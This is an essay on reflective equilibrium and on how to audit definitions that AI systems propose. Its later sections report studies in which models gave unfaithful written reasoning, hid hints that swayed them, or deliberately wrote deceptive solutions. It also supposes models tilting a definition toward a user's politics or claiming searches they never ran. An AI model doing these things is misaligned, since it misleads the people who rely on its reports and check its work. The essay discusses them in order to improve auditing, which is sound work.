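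Beisbart and Brun compare this with physics. Physicists have several rival accounts of why a quantum measurement gives a definite result, and each does better by some standards and worse by others. It would be odd to blame one's theory of justification for that. But physicists agree on which experiments they are trying to explain. If two theorists of democracy end up with different concepts, it is less clear that they are still discussing the same thing.

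Rawls gave a popular explanation when he distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it. On his account of the concept, institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between people in assigning basic rights and duties, and when their rules strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception specifies which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. Utilitarians and their critics can disagree about those specifics while sharing the concept, so they are still disagreeing about the same thing.

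Brun thinks this works for simple cases such as enfranchisement. Everyone can agree that people are enfranchised if they have the right to vote in the relevant elections, and then argue about what age or period of residence to require. In other debates, people dispute the supposed core itself. As Christine Swanton has shown, theorists of freedom do not even agree on how many things the word relates. "She is free" mentions one, "she is free from interference" mentions two, and "she is free from interference to speak" mentions three. Antony Flew and Wallace Matson objected to Rawls's definition of the concept of justice on the grounds that justice traditionally means giving each person their due.

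A core concept also does not always exist when the inquiry begins. Michael Hardimon's work on race separates several concepts that ordinary usage does not distinguish, and one of them needs biological notions that nobody could have supplied before working out the theory. A concept that emerges from one person's theory is likely to suit that theory, and the theorist would have to show that rivals use it too. Brun adds that theorists who seem to describe a concept are often proposing one. Flew and Matson were therefore uncharitable to treat Rawls's definition as a failed report of traditional usage.

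Brun replaces the shared core with a shared starting point. Two theorists of democracy may begin by agreeing that Sweden is a democracy and North Korea is not, that democracy requires voting, and that a theocracy is not a democracy. They need not agree on a definition or give every commitment the same weight. One might readily give up the judgment that ancient Athens was a democracy, because women and slaves had no vote there, while the other keeps it and accepts a more complicated theory. They will finish with different concepts, but each concept is a proposal for replacing what they both started with, so they have something to disagree about.

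Brun borrows Carnap's test of practical clarity to decide how much agreement is enough. The test is whether one person can predict how another will use a word in ordinary cases. The theorists are not talking past each other if it is practically clear to them that they use the word in the same way in the contexts that matter. They must also share the usage, not just predict it, since anyone can predict that a North Korean official will call North Korea democratic without using the word as the official does. The standard is deliberately loose, because if people had to share exact rules from the beginning, they would already need to have what they were trying to construct.

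One difficulty is that people share a commitment only if they mean the same thing by the other words in it. Two people who both say "Macedonia is democratic" do not share a commitment if one means the country now called North Macedonia and the other means the Greek region. To rule this out, they need to share commitments about Macedonia, which contain further words. Brun accepts that the requirement spreads in this way, but points out that appealing to a shared core has the same problem, because its defenders must explain how people share the notions in the definition. In practice, a confusion about Macedonia is easy to detect, but a confusion about "the people" in "rule by the people" would be harder, and theorists of democracy could share a long list of examples without noticing it.

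Starting from the same judgments also doesn't guarantee that a later theory will stay on the subject. Someone might begin with the usual judgments about democracy and conclude that a society is democratic whenever its government acts in the people's best interest. Brun says that this might be an account of beneficial government, but it isn't a theory of democracy, because it abandons the firm commitment that the people take some part, direct or indirect, in political decisions. Each rival theory therefore has to meet the condition on respecting initial commitments separately. Even then, confusion can return if both theorists call their new concepts "democracy" and forget that they have replaced the old one. Using a separate name, as Carnap's zoologists did with "piscis", is a simple remedy.

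Brun leaves open what people should do when they find an equally justified rival. For moral judgments, as Brun, Betz and Beisbart summarize him, Tersman holds that a person who disagrees with an equally competent judge should no longer treat the disputed judgment as a considered one or use it as input. Rival definitions are often easier to deal with, because people can keep both concepts under different names, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel did with information. But a court or an astronomical society may need a single definition. If two are equally justified by reflective equilibrium, its members will have to choose on other grounds and should say that they did.

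### The final state and the route to it

Suppose two zoologists have the same evidence, judgments and aims, and hold the same definition of "fish". One arrived at it through years of revision, and the other thought of it on a walk. Whether the first is better justified depends on what justifies a definition. Beisbart and Brun distinguish two readings of the method. On the consequentialist reading, the final state matters, and we can say what makes it good without mentioning the process, which is only a means of reaching it. On the proceduralist reading, the state is justified because the rules of the process led to it. They add that intermediate views are possible and that philosophers have barely examined the question.

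The readings differ on some runs of the formal model. A simulated inquirer sometimes follows every rule and stops at a state that scores below the best one available. A proceduralist would call the result justified, while a consequentialist would say the inquirer has fallen short. DebateLab's argument for the rules, that they usually lead to high-scoring states, is consequentialist.

Proceduralists must explain why these rules have any authority. A rule of adopting the first definition in the dictionary would also end every inquiry, but nobody thinks it would justify the result. The obvious explanation is that good rules tend to produce good states, but proceduralists who give it concede the argument to the consequentialist. They could instead say that following the rules is simply what it means to treat one's reasons fairly, as some people say of a fair trial. That answer is more attractive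 when nobody can describe a good outcome in advance, but with definitions people usually can, at least roughly, because they know what they want the concept for.

Rawls did not require anyone to go through the process. According to Lohse's *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (2024), Rawls held that a theory is justified to the extent that it results from the process or that someone can rationally reconstruct it as a result. Rawls wrote of his own theory, "I shall not, of course, actually work through this process." Lohse distinguishes an actual reading, on which beliefs are justified only if the process produced them, from a hypothetical reading, on which they are justified if the process could have produced them. Lohse adopts the hypothetical reading and knows of no philosopher who treats the method as the only way of actually generating justified beliefs. Brun also describes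 the process as a reconstruction of how someone could have reached a position from some initial commitments, whether or not anyone actually reached it that way.

On the hypothetical reading, the definition of the zoologist who went for a walk is no less justified, provided that a series of defensible adjustments leads to it from the zoologist's initial commitments. This reading is still more demanding than judging only the final state, because a state could have every good feature but be unreachable from the inquirer's initial commitments. Beisbart and Brun list it as an open question whether anyone can specify the process so that every equilibrium is reachable.

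"Could have" is an easy standard to meet, however, because nearly every claim in the simulations belonged to some equilibrium. Someone who already has a definition may be tempted to pick only initial commitments that lead to it. This temptation also matters when people audit a definition from an AI system. The reconstruction has to begin with commitments that people really hold and that the defender did not select to reach the definition. Even then, if another defensible route from the same start leads to a rival definition, the defender has shown only that their own is permissible.

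Some of the actual history matters on any of these readings. A student who has merely deduced from the gill definition that whales are not fish can't cite that judgment as support for the definition, even if an experienced zoologist who has dissected whales can. A consequentialist who requires the final state to have some independent credibility must therefore ask why people accept the judgments in it, but need not ask in what order they made their revisions.

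## What can be checked when an AI system does the adjusting

A language model asked for a definition usually gives the wording and a paragraph of reasons. To find out where the verdicts behind it came from, and whether other revisions would have worked as well, a reader needs a record of how the definition was developed. Philosophers rarely provide one for their own definitions. Smith (2023), in *Digitising reflective equilibrium*, complains that theorists publish only fragments of their equilibria, so readers have to trust that a coherent whole exists in somebody's head or notes. Tanja Rechnitzer's detailed application of the method to a precautionary principle is an exception. Smith attributes much of the incomplete reporting to the labour of tracking every judgment and principle by hand. When software does the adjusting, most of that labour is unnecessary because the program can easily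 save each step.

### What belongs in the record

Smith wants theorists to keep a record of the judgments they accepted or rejected, the principles they tried, changed or dropped, the relevant background theories, and how these all bear on one another. A computer also needs weights and a stopping rule. An auditor (anyone who checks a definition they did not produce) can then recompute an inference, replay the process, change one input and run it again, or use their judgment.

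| Item | What to write down | What an auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pool | Every case, principle and rival definition under consideration, in full wording | Add a sentence and rerun; judge what is missing |
| Inferential links | Which sentences follow from which, and the factual assumptions behind each step | Recompute each entailment; check the facts |
| Initial commitments | Each claim, who held it, why, and how firmly | Ask the people named; drop or reweight a claim and rerun |
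| Theoretical aims | The purpose, the measures, their weights, and the date when someone fixed them | Vary the weights and rerun; judge the purpose |
| Revisions | The state before and after each change, and the reason | Replay, if fixed rules produced the change; otherwise judge the reason |
| Ties and rejected alternatives | Every option that scored as well, and the serious ones that lost | Follow the other branch; rescore the losers |
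| Stopping rule | The condition for stopping, chosen in advance | Run another round and see whether anything changes; judge the condition |

The software for the model by Beisbart and colleagues already saves much of this. re-models' *Introduction of using the package rethon* explains that a user can export a run as a file, which contains the number of sentences, the arguments, the weights and penalties, each successive theory and set of commitments, and any options that tied with the chosen one. In the test case where a random tie-break decides between a and b, the file for a run that ends with a also lists the theory "b and c", which tied with "a and g" in the first step. An auditor can therefore see that the run might have gone the other way, and can tell the program to follow every branch.

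But the file identifies sentences only by number, so an auditor can confirm that sentence 1 entails sentence 3 without knowing whether either is about fish. It also gives no source for the initial commitments and leaves out alternatives that narrowly lost. An auditor can recompute those alternatives when there are seven sentences, but nobody could do so for a hundred, so whoever runs the process would have to save them along the way.

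The record should also include the rules. The tutorial by re-models demonstrates two altered versions of the program. One removes the square from the formula for account. The other compares each new set of commitments with the latest set instead of the initial one, which removes the main protection against a gradual change of subject. Starting from c, d and e, both versions go through the same theories and commitments as the standard program. An auditor who had only that sequence couldn't tell which version had run, so they wouldn't know whether the rules had kept the inquirer to the original subject.

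A language model is harder to replay. The auditor needs the exact model version, the full prompts (including any instructions the user never saw) and the settings that control its random choice of words. The developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. If an exact replay is impossible, the proposer can at least repeat the process many times and record how often each definition comes out.

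For people who keep such a record by hand, Smith recommends note-taking programs in which each judgment or principle is a separate note. The user can tag a note as an initial commitment, later change the tag to "discarded", "replaced" or "adjusted", and link the note to another that gives the reason. Links in these programs normally run both ways, but one-way links are worth the extra trouble for definitions, because a two-way link doesn't show whether a verdict supports a rule or merely follows from it. Smith also concedes that current programs are poor at tracking how a position developed, which is much of what an auditor wants to know.

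### What is missing from the pool

An auditor can test the sentences in the record but cannot tell from it whether a sentence was left out. In the fish example, the inquirer who began with five commitments adopted the gill definition and excluded whales. Suppose someone deletes only that definition from the pool. The water definition now scores 0.919 in the first step, ahead of 0.887 for its best rival, a list of four separate principles. The inquirer then gives up the beliefs that all fish have gills and that no fish suckles its young. The run ends in full equilibrium with a score of 0.989, and whales count as fish.

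Nothing in this record looks wrong. Every inference is valid, a replay gives the same result, and another round of adjustment changes nothing. The score also looks excellent, since the maximum is 1. The auditor would have to think of the gill definition independently, because nothing in the record points to it.

Missing cases are easier to find than missing definitions. An auditor can list every combination of a definition's conditions, with each condition either met or unmet. The three conditions for a planet give eight combinations, including a round body that has cleared its orbit but does not orbit the sun. That describes planets around other stars, so a record that never mentions them is missing an obvious case. But the method works only with conditions that somebody has thought of.

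Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by sampling it twice and counting the overlap. Two people could estimate the number of hard cases for a definition in the same way. Suppose one of them lists 12 cases, the other lists 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's cases. If they also found about half of all the cases, their 10 cases imply a total of about 20. The two lists together contain 16, so about 4 are still missing. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. Two language models trained on much the same text might both list the same 10 famous cases, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that there are no others.

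### Handing the inferences to a machine

The inferential links are the easiest part to automate. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) describes a method for working out the concepts that arguments take for granted. An interpreter translates an argument into formal logic, and a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, checks whether the conclusion follows. If it doesn't, the interpreter changes the translation or adds a meaning postulate, a sentence that fixes how terms relate, such as "no mammal is a fish". The interpreter also checks that each argument still supports or attacks the others as its author intended, then repeats the process. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller regard the resulting concepts, as characterized by the final postulates, as explicata in Carnap's sense. They had tried the method on arguments in metaphysics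 with people making the choices, and offered only design ideas for a highly automated version.

One of Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's own examples shows a limit of the prover. If a speaker assumes that all fish live in water but doesn't say so, a theory about pets that contains the sentence "Nemo lives in the bucket" can be consistent even if "the bucket" refers to a dry cage. Software can search for interpretations like this, but a person has to recognize that the speaker didn't mean them. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller accept that no machine can check a theory against a concept that people have never put into words. A prover can therefore confirm that the definition of piscis excludes whales, but not that piscis is similar enough to the everyday concept of a fish.

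The method also favours translations that make the arguments work. This is reasonable when interpreting an author charitably, but it is a poor way to justify a definition, because the definition is then chosen to fit the argument.

### Models that revise their own beliefs

Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, let language models do the revising. They simulated groups of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent opinion about how to rank items from a list of 200, for example tennis players by height. The simulated authors expressed their opinions in a tiny artificial language. Betz and Richardson then trained 120 small models, each on the texts of a different group. To measure a model's degree of belief in a sentence, they hid the word for "taller" or "smaller" and recorded the probability the model gave to "taller".

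Many of the models were inconsistent, although every author was consistent. This can happen if three authors rank players from tallest to shortest as A, B, C, as B, C, A, and as C, A, B. Two authors then think A is taller than B, two think B is taller than C, and two think C is taller than A. A model that matches these votes gives a probability of 2/3 to each of three claims that cannot all be true. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. In the experiment, the models' beliefs stayed close to the authors' votes wherever most authors had an opinion, and some models violated up to a fifth of the consistency constraints. Something similar may happen with definitions, since a model trained on text by people with different concepts of a planet could reproduce a mixture that none of them held.

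Each model then went through 600 rounds of training on its own writing. In every round it generated texts from sentences it strongly believed and trained on the sentences from the best-scoring texts. These texts contained valid conclusions far more often than self-contradictions, and some of the conclusions were sentences to which the model had given a low probability. Training on them made its beliefs more consistent. In one set of models, trained on texts by 15 authors who disagreed widely and could express only some of their beliefs, the share of violated constraints fell from about 15% to less than 4%. More training on the original texts brought no comparable improvement. The changes also shrank over time, so the models seemed to be approaching a stable state.

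The experiment has a clear result, but it covers only part of reflective equilibrium. The models had no separate theory to systematize their beliefs and no theoretical aims, and they were not required to respect the beliefs they began with. There was also no fact about how tall the players were. Reversing every comparison in a consistent ranking produces another ranking that is just as consistent, so the improvement in consistency is not evidence of accuracy. Betz and Richardson acknowledge this and leave open whether the procedure would work on models trained on natural language.

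An auditor would also have no list of revisions with a reason for each, because the revisions took place in the models' numerical parameters. Researchers can still measure the models' beliefs before and after the revisions and read the texts in between.

### Searching for the most coherent answers

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea on ordinary language models. It measures the coherence of a set of answers by the probability the model gives to all of them together. In one example, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and practically nobody puts it on only one of them. Mustard is more popular on burgers, at 35%, but the people who choose it divide evenly between ketchup and other sauces for their fries, so no pair with mustard gets more than 17.5%. Mayonnaise on both is therefore the most coherent pair, although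 it is not the favourite for either food.

In the basic procedure, the program picks a question, shows the model its answers to all the other questions, has it answer the chosen question again, and repeats. Qiu and colleagues tried a variant with a small model on sets of 100 school mathematics problems. In the best of four settings, the model's average accuracy rose from 25% to 36% over 40 rounds, although nobody gave it any correct answers. Accuracy on problems outside the set rose from roughly 30% to 40%. Most of the gain came in about the first 20 rounds. After many rounds the text sometimes became unnatural, and in early trials the answers occasionally collapsed into a narrow range. Qiu and colleagues think the procedure may have pushed coherence too far and suggest stopping once accuracy or readability begins to fall.

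That advice works for mathematics, where somebody can look up the answers. Nobody can look up the correct definition, so whoever runs the process must use some other standard to decide when to stop, and an auditor can only judge whether that decision was sensible.

Critics of coherence often point out that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues answer that a model's earlier training on vast amounts of text makes most coherent falsehoods improbable, though they leave open whether this is enough to single out one equilibrium. Their answer is reasonable for arithmetic, but with definitions, relying on that training makes the method conservative, because the text reflects how people already use the word. A model trained only on text from before 2006 would give a high probability to answers that call Pluto a planet, however good the case for a new concept was.

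In another experiment, more useful to an auditor, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest solutions to mathematics problems and deliberately wrong but convincing ones. A much weaker model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately. The honest ones scored higher when the researchers instead measured how much more probable the solutions to related problems became when taken together. Because GPT-5 was told to deceive, it is unclear whether the method would catch a model that misled people without instructions. Still, the result suggests that an auditor could ask a model to define "moon", "star" and "dwarf planet" as well as "planet", and check whether the definitions fit together.

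### Proposals without experiments

Brophy recommends wide reflective equilibrium as a way to understand and improve how developers align language models, but reports no test of it. Brophy expects a language model governed by fixed rules to follow the letter of the rules while evading their purpose, and suggests giving the rules heavy weight but keeping them open to revision. A record of the adjustments would then need to show how the rules and their weights changed, as well as how judgments about cases changed.

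*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that a person and an AI system reflect together. Its example is someone who wants to negotiate fairly and must decide what fairness means. Suppose two parties are dividing 100 euros. The first made 70% of the investment, and the second has 80% of the need. Dividing by investment gives them 70 and 30, dividing equally gives 50 each, and dividing by need gives 20 and 80. The system can calculate all three and raise an alarm if an agreement departs from the principle the person has chosen. The person and the system may each call for a revision, but the person makes the final decision.

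Jonker and colleagues would log every change and the reasoning behind it, including any decision that no further expertise is needed. The practice of logging such decisions is worth copying, because people easily assume a record is complete when it doesn't show which checks were skipped.

### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

The formal model's program writes each state to a file as it computes it. A language model's explanation of its definition, however, is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what determined the wording.

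Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested for this by giving models multiple-choice questions first without and then with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. A model could similarly shift its definition of "poverty" towards a user's apparent politics and then justify the new definition entirely in terms of household budgets.

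Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the problem without planting anything. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The two studies are compatible, because a model can leave out what influenced it without contradicting itself. All of these models are old by now, so the percentages are a reason to test current models but can't predict how they will do.

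A model's report of what it did needs checking too. Its record might include the line "searched for counterexamples and found none" whether the search was thorough or the database never opened. To find out which happened, an auditor needs a log of the actual queries and error messages, recorded by the software that runs the model rather than by the model. The auditor can use this log to confirm that a search took place, but not to establish why the model then preferred one definition to another.

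An auditor can test a model's stated reason by changing the case so that the reason no longer applies. If a model writes that Pluto is not a planet because it hasn't cleared its orbit, the auditor can describe an imaginary Pluto that has cleared its orbit and is otherwise the same. Suppose the model classifies the real Pluto as not a planet in 90 of 100 runs. If it gives the same verdict on the imaginary one in 88 of 100 runs, the stated reason probably made little difference. If it does so in only 15, the reason probably mattered. The first result is less conclusive, because the model may have two reasons that are each sufficient, and removing one would then leave the verdict unchanged.

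### Judging a reconstruction instead

A defender of definitions made by AI can reply that people don't need to know how the AI actually reached a definition. On the hypothetical reading of reflective equilibrium, it is enough that a defensible route to the definition exists, whether or not anyone took it. The reply is right about a good deal, since a valid inference stays valid whoever wrote it. If a definition of poverty picks out the households that can't afford heating, it does so even if the model chose the wording for a bad reason.

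The reply fails when the strength of the evidence depends on how it was obtained. Suppose a model presents 20 cases, and its definition gets all of them right. If the definition were wrong about 10% of all relevant cases, a random sample of 20 would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing no failures. So the 20 successes are some evidence for the definition if the cases were drawn at random. They are almost no evidence if the model went through 200 cases and kept 20 that fitted, but the reconstruction looks the same either way.

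Language models also make it easy to reconstruct an argument for almost any definition. A person might need days to work out a respectable argument for one definition, which discourages them from doing it for ten, but a model can write arguments for ten rival definitions in a few minutes. The proposer can then publish the one they like. Auditors should ask how many definitions the proposer tried this with, and can themselves have a model argue for the rivals.

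Often, though, an auditor doesn't need the history, because they can collect new evidence. They could draw households at random from a register, ask people who haven't seen the definition which households are poor, and compare the answers with what the definition implies. After that, it hardly matters how the model chose its 20 cases or found its wording. This works well for "poverty", where there are millions of households to sample. It works less well for "planet", because astronomers have already argued over most of the difficult bodies in the solar system, and few people can judge them without having heard of the official definition.

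### The comparison with assurance cases

Engineers have long kept a similar record, called an assurance case. It is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, matches Elgin's account of reflective equilibrium with Assurance 2.0, a method for building such cases. Commitments appear as explicit claims and assumptions, and test results and operating experience connect them to the world. Engineers also record defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if true, and revise the case as they address them.

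People could write an assurance case for a definition. The main claim might be that a definition of poverty is adequate for allocating housing benefit in one city. A defeater might be that it misses families whose income is above the threshold but goes almost entirely on debt repayments. The officials would then have to change the definition, show that there are few such families, or openly accept the gap. Unlike the formal model's file, an assurance case has no scores and nobody can replay it. But each claim specifies a use and a setting, which the formal model leaves out. An objection can also stay in the record after someone has answered it, so a later reader can judge the answer.

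An engineer can also check the case for a pump's reliability against how the pump performs, since a failure would be evidence against that case. A definition is a stipulation, so events can't count against it in this way, but they can count against the claim that it is adequate. For example, the city could agree beforehand how many successful appeals would trigger a review, and then count them.

Bloomfield worries that automation will produce assurance cases that look coherent although no human understands them. People tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, and fluent machine-written text could make this worse. Bloomfield therefore proposes that those responsible for a decision write a Personal Understanding Statement, setting out what they understand in a form others can challenge. A second document, the Understanding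 Basis, would explain why the available understanding is sufficient for the decision.

Bloomfield describes this as work in progress, and an official could get around it by having a model write the statement too. Questions asked in person would be harder to evade. Before the city adopts the definition, a colleague could describe a family that isn't in the record and ask the official whether it counts as poor, why, and what would change their mind.
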